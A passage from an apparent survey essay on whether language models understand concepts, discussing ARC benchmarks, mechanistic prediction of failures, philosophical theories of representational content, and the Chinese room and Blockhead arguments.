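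Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to judge several examples correctly as well. This helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly, and a system that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

Their test of consistency doesn't depend on a human baseline. They had models produce an example or non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, which is a lot for a system with a stable concept. The figure was about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, both of which are reasoning models. But DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the editing tasks. Inconsistency can't explain most of those failures, so either it applied a stable concept that differed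 from the graders' or it had trouble carrying out the edits.

### Puzzles with new rules

An altered problem may still have been in the training data, since people have written about base 9 and chess with rearranged pieces. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to avoid this by giving each puzzle its own rule. A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

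In a much simplified version with rows of numbers, the examples might show 1 0 0 becoming 0 0 1 and 2 0 0 becoming 0 0 2. The rule could be to reverse the row or to move the nonzero number to the right-hand end. These rules give different answers for 0 3 0, so a good puzzle needs an example that rules one of them out.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why he wanted such puzzles. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. High skill alone proves little, because a developer can "buy" it with enough training data. If there are only a few examples of each rule, the thinking goes, there is nothing nearby to interpolate between. (*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient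 learning is a sign of it.)

For years, results on ARC seemed to support his view. Then scores on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, began to rise. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. The two methods that contributed most were program synthesis and test-time training. In program synthesis, a system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, with a neural network guiding the search. In test-time training, the system adjusts its weights using the examples from the puzzle it is trying to solve.

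The second version of ARC-AGI was designed to be hard for systems that had beaten the first by using more computing power. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second in May 2025, though scores below 5% may be noise. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), but that may not be the current record.

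ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive environments in which the player has to find out both how they work and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a model a score of (h/a)² on each level it finishes, where h is the number of actions a strong human player needs and a is the number the model takes. A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. A total score of 64% could therefore mean that the model finished every level with 25% more actions than the human, or that it matched the human in 64% of the environments and completed no levels in the rest.

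According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the environments are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and they require exploration, planning and memory, which the earlier puzzles didn't test. The leading models of March 2026 scored below 1%, but that figure is weak evidence of how later models perform.

### Have training and search covered the space?

According to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models have come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. This counts against the claim that language models cannot adapt to anything they haven't seen, but not against Chollet's account of intelligence, which is about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of efficiency by counting actions in the game, but it doesn't count the possibilities a model considers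 between actions or the similar games it saw in training.

So a sceptic can still attribute the models' skill to training on similar puzzles and to search. Every puzzle may be new, but its ingredients, such as reflections, counting and moving objects, are not, and enough training and search could cover most combinations. That would explain why scores dropped sharply with each new version. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. But the new versions were also harder, and much of what people do when they solve these puzzles is learn many ingredients and combine them to fit a new case.

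This reply also risks being unfalsifiable, as does the idea of interpolation along a curved surface. *PotARCin* suggests a way to test the question by checking whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related tasks. A model that has the rule should be able to, while one that found the right grid by some narrower method may not.

### Slips or missing knowledge?

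Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge in practice. A tired person who makes a mistake in a long sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. Defenders of language models apply this distinction to them too. Wu and colleagues think people might also do worse at arithmetic in base 9 when short of time, but not when they have enough time to check their work. They admit it is debatable whether their tests gave models a comparable chance.

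If failures are only slips, help that adds no new rule should remove them. In base 8, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 99.9% with the 16 worked examples, which roughly matches this prediction. O1-preview's near-perfect scores on some rare tasks when it could reason for longer also fit.

Accuracy on longer sums can also help show whether a model's mistakes are independent. If a model has the same chance of getting each column right, regardless of the others, then doubling the number of columns should square its accuracy. GPT-4 got 38.6% of two-digit sums right in base 9, so we would expect 15% for four digits, and it scored 14.6%. But in base 11 we would expect 32% and it scored 8.9%, and it also did worse than expected in bases 8, 10 and 16. Independent mistakes therefore don't fully explain its errors, though longer sums might also cause mistakes in tracking its position.

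The sceptic's best answer is that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. A person who slips while decoding a cipher gets a misspelt word, not a fluent sentence about the apocalypse. Mancoridis and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming. They say that no human would give this combination of answers.

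This is hard to agree with entirely, because many people know what a rhyme is, fail to find one, and can hear that they have failed.

If GPT-4o could tell that its lines didn't rhyme, that is a reason to think it had the concept of rhyme but couldn't use it while writing. In Wu and colleagues' logic task, models did better when the premises were true in the real world. People's expectations also interfere with their reasoning. Psychologists have long known that people judge arguments more accurately when the conclusions are believable.

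Still, it is hard to find a human parallel to the cipher example. If a model can go wrong in ways that no student would, a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. Mancoridis and colleagues overstate this when they say that exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. By their own definitions, an exam works as long as every misunderstanding a model might have leads to at least one wrong answer, so an exam could be valid even for a model whose misunderstandings are unlike ours. An unusual pattern of errors shows that a model's abilities work differently from ours, but not that it has no grasp of the concept.

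### Can a model's activations predict its failures?

We often can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it lacks a rule or has one that an unfamiliar input fails to trigger. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what happens inside a model, mainly Llama 3 8B. In one of the paper's five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Earlier work had found that models do this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results. Huang and colleagues used this finding to predict whether the model would answer an unfamiliar version of the task correctly.

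1. They find the part of the activations that carries the result of a comparison.
2. They copy that part from the new prompt into prompts that the model already answers correctly.
3. If the answers change as the known procedure says they should, they predict that the model will also answer the new prompt correctly.

The table compares this method with the best prediction based on the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its answer. A score of 1 means the method ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

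| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Prediction from confidence | Prediction from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, with lira instead of dollars | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, with names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
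| Following an instruction, with new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The method was best in eight of ten such comparisons. Its advantage was large where researchers knew the mechanism well and small in the last two rows, where they knew only part of it.

These results partly support both sides. The model has a procedure that works across different prompts, and when that procedure runs properly, the answer is usually right even if the prompt looks unfamiliar. But a change as irrelevant as a new currency sign can stop it from running properly. So a model sometimes fails on an altered problem even though it has the relevant mechanism, much as it might have the concept of a loop but fail to connect it to Brainfuck's brackets.

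It is unclear whether this approach will work for harder problems. Štefánik and colleagues have set up a competition on this question, in which entrants must predict whether a model that solved an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions. In early trials on one model with 8 billion weights, a simple probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on its uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method uses a known mechanism, and nobody has yet described one for olympiad problems.

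## Are these representations about the world or only about text?

Claude uses a "Texas" feature when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. This feature may be about a place in North America, or only about how the word "Texas" and the words that usually appear near it are used in text, and both descriptions predict the same answers.

The descriptions imply different things about whether Claude is mistaken when the world changes and the text doesn't. Suppose Texas moved its government to Houston last night and nobody has written about it yet. Claude is now wrong if the feature is about Texas, but not if it is about text, because "Austin" is still the most likely next word. Philosophers use "content" to mean what a representation is about, and they disagree about what determines it.

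### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a model can't learn the pairs, however much text it sees.

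Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

As long as A only wants to chat, the octopus may succeed in posing as B. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, the octopus can say "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails, and the new message is worded similarly. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

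The story combines a prediction about what text-only systems can do with a claim about what their words mean. Bender and Koller tested the prediction on GPT-2. Its advice about the bear included punching it and running to the store. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrongly argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are such models, and they add most pairs of numbers below 100 correctly.

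Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because people keep saying new things, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But the network that learned clock arithmetic solved sums it had never seen, which it could not have memorised. A system can find a rule that covers new cases, whether or not we call the result meaning.

Their other claim is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and giving good advice in words doesn't refute that. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that comes closer to refuting it. They showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked for the direction of the 1. After seeing examples of only northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could also name southerly and westerly ones. It also adapted when the researchers rotated the grids so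 that the usual directions no longer applied. By analogy, an octopus that had seen a few of the islanders' objects might be able to match some of their other words to objects itself. But GPT-3 was matching words to grids made of text, not to physical objects.

Bender and Koller's argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from pictures or from signs that a conversation succeeded. Many commercial models now train on images and on human ratings, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. It still matters for the many features a model could have learned from text alone.

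### Meaning from relations

Bender and Koller assume that meaning requires reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject this assumption in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing but is still meaningful. We can reason that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, although there is no such king. Postage stamps do exist, but a stamp could be microscopic or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

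On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this its conceptual role. The octopus then resembles a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O. It has parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, including what coconuts look like.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can't tell what a model means from its training data or training task, and that we have to look at how its internal states relate to one another. They think a model could learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, much as someone could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

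One difficulty is that the same relations can fit different meanings. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a network has two states, p and q, and an operation that combines them as follows:

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| p with p | p |
| p with q | q |
| q with p | q |
| q with q | q |

If p is TRUE and q is FALSE, the operation is AND, because the result is TRUE only when both inputs are. But if p is FALSE and q is TRUE, the operation is OR. Adding NOT doesn't help, since it swaps the two values under both readings. To choose between the readings, we need to know something else, such as which state leads the system to assert a sentence.

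A large network of concepts rules out many more rival readings than this small one does, but internal relations alone probably could not tie the network to one particular part of the world. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They explain well how a model could mean something by "justice", but meaning something by "Texas" seems to also require reference.

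### Information and causes

Informational theories say that a state can represent only what it carries information about. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that p if

P(p | state) = 1

under suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make p more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models pass, because probes can read facts about the world from their activations.

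This is an easy condition to meet, since smoke carries information about fire. It also doesn't tell us whether a feature is about Texas or about text. With its weights fixed, a text-only model's activations depend on the world only through the text it receives, and a signal can't gain information along such a chain. So

I(world; activations) ≤ I(text; activations),

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. If a state were about whatever it carried most information about, a text-only model's states would always be about text. But by the same reasoning, human vision would be about patterns of light on the retina and never about cats. The amount of information can't be what picks out the right link in the chain.

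Causal theories say that a state is about whatever causes it in the right way. This explains why a photograph shows one identical twin and not the other, though it resembles both equally. These theories seem to imply that language models can't represent cats, since no cat directly causes their activations. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this text affects the model. They add that a causal link needn't run straight from the object to the state. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both.

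*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that our own links to the world are often just as indirect. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, we can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him because our community has kept using his name. The textbook also reports that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think models may inherit reference from that community.

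This may be right for names, but it makes reference very easy to achieve. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that a model would count as referring even if it had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops, because it would have the same connection to the community as any other model trained on that text.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, also required a representation to cause behaviour, and to do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, a condition that such a model would fail. The interventions on Othello-GPT's board and on Claude's Texas features are good evidence that these states cause behaviour. The evidence about ordinary reasoning is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which GPT-4 judged whether improvised objects counted as mops or pencils. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's physical structure and use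 than to the maker's purpose. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite failures, such as models that couldn't solve simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle.

### A map of what?

According to structural theories, representations work like maps, which represent a region because the distances between their marks match the distances between places. Activations in language models have similar patterns. Nearby towns tend to have similar activations, and several studies have found that a model's representations of colour words are arranged partly as people perceive the colours.

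The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that a match is trivial if we can choose the relations freely, which is a problem for such theories. Suppose three features lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another. They match three towns that are 30, 40 and 50 km apart. They also match any three coffee cups, if we define the "distance" between two cups as whatever number makes the match work.

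Søgaard answers that we can't choose freely, because a fixed measure, the angle between lists of activations, determines how similar two features are. He also requires that the relations be recognisable, such as distance in space or time. This second requirement matters more to his reply, because Newman's objection relies on our freedom in how we describe the world. Even with both requirements, the triangle fits any three towns with the right spacing, whether in Texas or in France.

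We can narrow the choice by asking how the system uses the match. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a match gives a state content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. Othello-GPT's representation of the board plausibly meets this condition, but Llama 2's representation of the coordinates of towns doesn't yet, because there is little evidence that the model uses it.

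The same paper identifies a further problem, which it calls text-boundedness. The model's tasks also consist of text, so a match with patterns in text might explain its success as well as a match with the world would. One could test this where geography and common belief differ. For example, if a model's coordinates put Reno west of San Diego, they match the Earth better than most people's mental maps. But a sceptic could reply that the model may have learned this from texts that list longitudes. The paper concludes only that text-based models may well represent the world, and that we need experiments to find out.

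### What did training select for?

According to teleosemantic theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets this function from a process of selection. Toads, for example, have a brain state that responds to small, dark, moving things. It helped their ancestors catch flies, so natural selection preserved it. If the state is about flies, a toad that snaps at a moving pellet has made a mistake, but Karen Neander argues that the state is about small, dark, moving things, in which case the toad has made no mistake.

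Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough to natural selection that we can say what a state is for by asking how it helped. Training keeps the weights that reduce the penalty. Unlike genetic mutation, it doesn't change them at random, but they see no reason why this should matter.

The difficulty is that training on text rewards predicting what people write, true or not. Suppose 80% of texts complete a certain sentence with a popular mistake and 20% with the truth. A model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.8 and the truth 0.2 has an average penalty of

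−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50.

If the model reverses the two probabilities and gives the truth 0.8, its penalty rises to 1.33, so training will push it towards the mistake.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues on teleosemantic grounds that the activations and features of a pretrained model represent which words occur together. It argues that fine-tuning then shifts them towards representing human beliefs rather than the world, because a rater who shares a popular mistake will reward the model for repeating it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly says that models get their connection to the world from human raters.

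In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's activations are ever about "dogs, uranium, elections, or rainstorms", and reach a more favourable conclusion. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, they argue that human feedback is meant to bring a model's output into line with the facts, and that this could give the model's states a function that involves the world.

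Both sides can accept the same account of training, in which the world influences what people write and their writing shapes the model. They disagree about which link in that chain the model represents, and much the same question arises about the toad. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting text. This is plausible, because writers make many different mistakes about the same facts. A model that tracks the facts, and separately tracks who tends to get them wrong, may need a shorter description than one that stores every combination of fact and writer. Training would then favour a state because it tracks the facts. Whether any particular feature arose this way is an empirical question.

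Some training also doesn't depend on what people believe, such as reinforcement learning that rewards a model when the program it writes passes its tests.

### Five positions

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions and adds his own. The positions differ on whether models grasp relations among expressions (for example, that buying a car implies buying a vehicle) and on whether the models' words refer to things.

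| Position | Relations among expressions? | Reference to things? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, through internal structure that matches the world | Pavlick |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through a causal chain of language use | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
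| 6 | Yes | Yes, through both structure and causal chains | Søgaard |

The table simplifies some views. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations lets you determine what a word refers to, so they don't clearly rule out reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might gain a connection to the world from its prompt, without any feedback.

Søgaard's main argument that models can learn what words refer to is that researchers have built bilingual dictionaries without using translations. They train a model on each language separately to represent each word as a list of numbers, then find the mapping that best fits one language's lists onto the other's. He thinks this would be impossible if models had learned only relations within a language. But both sets of lists come from text, so the method may show only that texts in two languages share a structure. Matches between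 language models and models trained on pictures are better evidence, because the picture models' representations don't come from text.

Bender and Koller anticipated this challenge. They wrote that if such methods ever translated as well as systems trained on real translations, this would seem either to contradict their conclusion or to show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

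Søgaard argues against the fifth position by imagining a model that is already so good at conversation that feedback training changes none of its weights. On the fifth position, the model's words would refer to things only after training, even though the model hasn't changed. Søgaard finds this absurd. It is less absurd if a model's history helps determine what its words refer to, just as a banknote's history determines whether it is genuine or a perfect forgery. But if two identical systems can differ in content, then content in this sense makes no difference to what they can do.

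Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is quite strong evidence that models represent the world, because the models meet conditions from all the theories. They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner might also meet some of these conditions to a degree. They have no strong view about the octopus itself.

### What content leaves open

A sentence can be about Texas even if its author has no evidence for it. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that training compresses text, keeping patterns that recur across many documents but losing the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. A historian who gives a date in a footnote can usually name the document it came from, whereas a model can write the same kind of footnote without drawing on any document. People forget their sources too, but they rarely produce a detailed reference by habit. Kelly adds that better prediction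 can't restore the missing links by itself. But if a model looks up a document and quotes it, a reader can check the source.

We also can't infer much about what else a system can do from what its representations are about. Wu distinguishes recognising something in different forms, applying a rule, learning a rule from a full description, learning one from examples, and retaining what one has learned. Evidence for one of these abilities isn't automatically evidence for another. For example, the interventions on Othello-GPT support the claim that it applies a representation of the board, but they don't show that it could learn a different game.

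Wu's example of the two map users distinguishes applying a representation from acquiring a new one. A system may also be able to acquire a representation from a description but not from examples. Suppose a system sorts devices by the rule "trigger and charge". It sees enough labelled examples to determine a new rule, "(trigger or gate) and charge", but has no procedure for inferring it from them. If we add a program that installs any rule someone states, the system can learn the new rule from a description but still not from examples. Models had roughly the opposite problem with Kalamang, where they learned more from translated sentences than from the stated grammar.

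### Why programs are a special case

What an English sentence communicates depends on its speaker and the world, but a program's behavior depends on the rules of its language, so Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as a function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They call this test ridiculous and unfair, which they say is their point, because a model can't learn how to run programs from the code alone.

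But they concede that real code includes unit tests, short checks such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`. This line gives a function's inputs and its correct output, so it provides part of the meaning relation. They say a model could learn from such lines only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests.

The model doesn't seem to need to be told that the line is a test, because training penalises it for giving 5 a low probability after `==` either way. Text can only describe a physical object such as a coconut, but a great deal of public text contains the actual inputs and outputs of programs, including printed results and error messages. It also contains whole interpreters. The model that wrote programs for the Karel robot likewise saw the grids before and after each program.

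The question of what the representations are about is also easier to answer for a Brainfuck program. If a cell holds 49, the program uses only that number, whereas a description of a coconut always leaves something out. The ambiguity between AND and OR also mostly stops being a problem. The same electronic circuit is an AND gate if high voltage stands for TRUE and an OR gate if low voltage does, but engineers only need to read the inputs and outputs consistently. Any system with the right inputs and outputs is running the program if its states change as the language's rules require. A structural match can therefore be enough for running a program, even if it isn't enough to make a feature represent Texas.

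But the rules don't define what a program is for. Whether `rate = 0.2` is correct in a tax program depends on the tax law and on what the user asked for. A model could know exactly what every line does and still write the wrong program because it misunderstood the request, which is the same problem the octopus had.

The gap between text and world therefore does little to support the sceptical argument about code. The argument's third premise is that a model has no concept of what the instructions do when a program runs. To defend it, a sceptic must show that the model either lacks internal states that follow the language's rules or doesn't use them. Researchers can test that for Brainfuck without first agreeing on a theory of content.

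## Which account of understanding fits the evidence?

Even if researchers ran those tests and found that a model has internal states that follow Brainfuck's rules and uses them when it writes programs, we would still need an account of understanding to say whether it understands Brainfuck. Two thought experiments from the early 1980s have shaped this debate. Each describes something that answers every question well but supposedly understands nothing. Only one of them gives us a reason to look at a model's activations.

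### Block's table of conversations

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types its next line. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought the only intelligence involved was the programmers'.

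Nobody could build this machine. If just ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. If two machines could give the same answers when only one is intelligent, then answers alone don't make a machine intelligent, and it matters how the machine produces them.

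The Blockhead argument shows that good conversation doesn't guarantee understanding, which is why evidence from probes and interventions is relevant. But it supports sceptics less than they sometimes think, because it doesn't show that any particular model lacks understanding. A model with 9 billion weights can't store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, so it must produce most of its replies without looking them up. Since a model can run crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side, Beckmann and Queloz would ask which mechanisms handle a given task, not whether the whole model is a Blockhead.

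Someone who thinks understanding depends only on what a system can do may accept that Block's machine understands, odd as that sounds. They could also object that the machine stops producing replies after an hour, while a person could keep talking. Block can reply that the table could be made longer. Since human lives are finite, some table would be long enough to cover any person's lifetime of conversation.

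### Searle's Chinese room

A year earlier, the philosopher John Searle had imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the book's English instructions for which symbols to write in response. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

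*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares the man in the room to a system that looks up its answers. But Searle meant his argument to cover every program, and the rule book could contain the weights of a language model. A person could run Qwen3.5-9B with pencil and paper, though each token would take roughly 9 billion multiplications, or nearly 300 years at one per second. The numbers that make up a feature would be on the paper, and changing them would change the answer, as in experiments on real models. Searle would say the person still understands nothing of the text. If his argument is sound, evidence from activations is irrelevant to whether a model understands, because it shows only which program is running.

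The most common reply to Searle is the "systems reply", which Freeborn puts in terms of his own account. According to this reply, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply say that two systems would then share one head. If we asked the man in English what he had just written, he would have no idea, but if we asked in Chinese, we would get a correct explanation. We would expect this if the memorised program understood Chinese and the man did not. They add that no single neuron understands Chinese either, so a system can understand something that its parts don't. Searle replied that brains have causal powers that programs lack, and he accepted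 that even a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's neurons would therefore understand nothing.

Others suggested putting the program in a robot, so that cameras and arms would connect its symbols to things. Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols. This exchange relates to the theories of content in the previous section.

The systems reply shows only that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the room understands it. Searle's argument then rests on our intuition that nothing else in the room could understand, and intuitions about a process that takes 300 years per token aren't very reliable. Still, anyone who shares Searle's view can fully answer the question about language models without any experiments.

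### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself?

Chen and colleagues compare two simple systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, called LOOK-UP, stores a table of measured distances. The other, called EQUATION, calculates the distance as

d = ½ × g × t²,

where t is the time in seconds and g is about 9.8. For three seconds, this gives 44.1 metres. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. "Dr Benchmark" says LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scored higher. "Dr Decode" says EQUATION does, because it contains the relation between time and distance.

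The two scientists agree on every fact about the systems, but Dr Benchmark thinks understanding consists in performing well, while Dr Decode thinks performance is only evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues call the first view ability-based and the second model-based. Either view can also require that the system acquired its ability or model in the right way, or has certain experiences.

If an ability-based account requires success in new cases, EQUATION ranks above LOOK-UP, as it does on a model-based account. If the table has no entry for 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP gives no answer, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres.

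Each account also has a weakness that the other helps to address. If a model-based account required only the right internal states, someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravity would count as understanding it even if they kept misapplying it. On an ability-based account, we have to judge how far an ability extends beyond the cases anyone has tested, and the internal states are often our best guide to that. Interventions on a model help with both problems because they link an internal state to what the model does.

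Chen and colleagues also insist that we specify which system we mean and what it is supposed to understand. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the Brainfuck problems when it could run code freely and hardly any when it couldn't, so "GPT-5.4 understands Brainfuck" may be true of the model with tools and false of the model alone. Understanding the eight commands is also different from understanding how to build a long program out of them. These distinctions would settle some disputes, but Chen and colleagues deliberately don't say which account of understanding is right.

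### Freeborn's four criteria

Freeborn does propose an account, though he calls it deliberately thin. On his view, a system understands some property of a target to the extent that it meets four criteria:

1. The system contains a model of some aspect of the target that is good enough for its purpose.
2. This model tracks the property and doesn't merely memorise it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target. These are fixed ways of turning the target into inputs, and outputs into claims about the target.
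4. The system can use the model to work out at least approximate facts about the property.

Freeborn applies these criteria to small networks and says that language models need separate treatment, but the criteria could be applied to Brainfuck as follows. The target is a program, and the property is what it prints. The internal model would be a set of states that follow the pointer and the cells. The bridge principles would include the division of the program into tokens. To meet the fourth criterion, the language model has to predict the output itself. If only a researcher's probe can recover the contents of the cells, the result is evidence about the first criterion but doesn't satisfy the fourth.

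For the second criterion, Freeborn suggests changing something that shouldn't matter and checking that the prediction stays the same. This is easy in Brainfuck, because adding `><` anywhere in a program moves the pointer right and back, and adding `+-` changes a cell and restores it, so neither affects the output. If a model predicts the output correctly before such a change but not after, its success probably depended on what the program looked like.

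On this account, understanding comes in degrees, which Freeborn illustrates with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded where the planets had been and could predict their positions for a while by interpolation. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and Newton derived the ellipses from an inverse-square force. Gauss explained the inverse square by geometry. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere of area 4πr² at distance r, so at twice the distance it covers four times the area and is a quarter as strong. At each step, a fact that people had accepted as basic turned out to follow from something else.

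Freeborn grants Brahe some understanding, but very little. So even if a language model only interpolates, it may still understand something. A sceptic can reply that predicting as Brahe did is what they mean by *not* understanding. In that case, the two sides disagree about how much is required to count as understanding, not about what models do.

Freeborn also trained networks on a small part of Brahe's data for Mars. One learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It captured some regularities, such as the periods when Mars appears to move backwards, but nothing in it represented an orbit. The other had to describe an ellipse and calculate the position from it. It found an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern values of about 687 days and 0.093. As Freeborn acknowledges,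 the second network did well largely because he had given it Kepler's main idea and left it only the numbers to find.

The fourth criterion is harder to apply than it looks. In another example, Freeborn trained a network to calculate a number for each point in space, where the number is 0 on the surface of a doughnut shape. The surface that the network learned had one hole, and Freeborn concludes that the network understood this property of the shape. But the network only outputs a number for one point at a time. A separate program draws the surface, and then someone can count the holes. Freeborn calls this program the investigator's tool in one footnote, but in the next he treats it as part of the system that understands. If the program is the investigator's tool, the network doesn't work out the number of holes and fails the fourth criterion.

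The same question arises for a coding agent and its interpreter. Freeborn would count a tool as part of the system only if it is in place beforehand, runs as part of normal operation and contributes to the system's own competence. GPT-5.4's interpreter plausibly qualifies, because the agent itself decided when to run it and what to do with the results.

### Fractured understanding

Networks rarely meet what Freeborn calls the ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few explicit principles explain many different cases. His *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that they typically have real understanding that falls short of this ideal in five ways. The examples in the table come from experiments described earlier, and only some of them are his.

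| Form of fracture | What it means | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic misalignment | The network's variables aren't the natural ones for the subject | Othello-GPT stores "mine" and "yours", not black and white |
| Non-reducibility | Many local rules do the work of a few general ones | Llama 3 8B adds with a collection of heuristics |
| Local fracturing | A harmless change can switch the network to different behaviour | Llama 3 8B judges price ranges less well in lira than in dollars |
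| Dependence on proxies | The network relies on something that goes with the right answer only in its training data | An image network recognises animals by their usual background |
| Representational fragmentation | Separate factors are mixed together inside the network | Changing one weight distorts the whole picture of the skull |

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can fit its data with a patchwork of local rules, training tends to find such patchworks before it finds a general rule, and once the errors are small there is little pressure to reorganise. The network that learned clock arithmetic did reach a general rule, because weight decay kept up the pressure and a simple rule existed.

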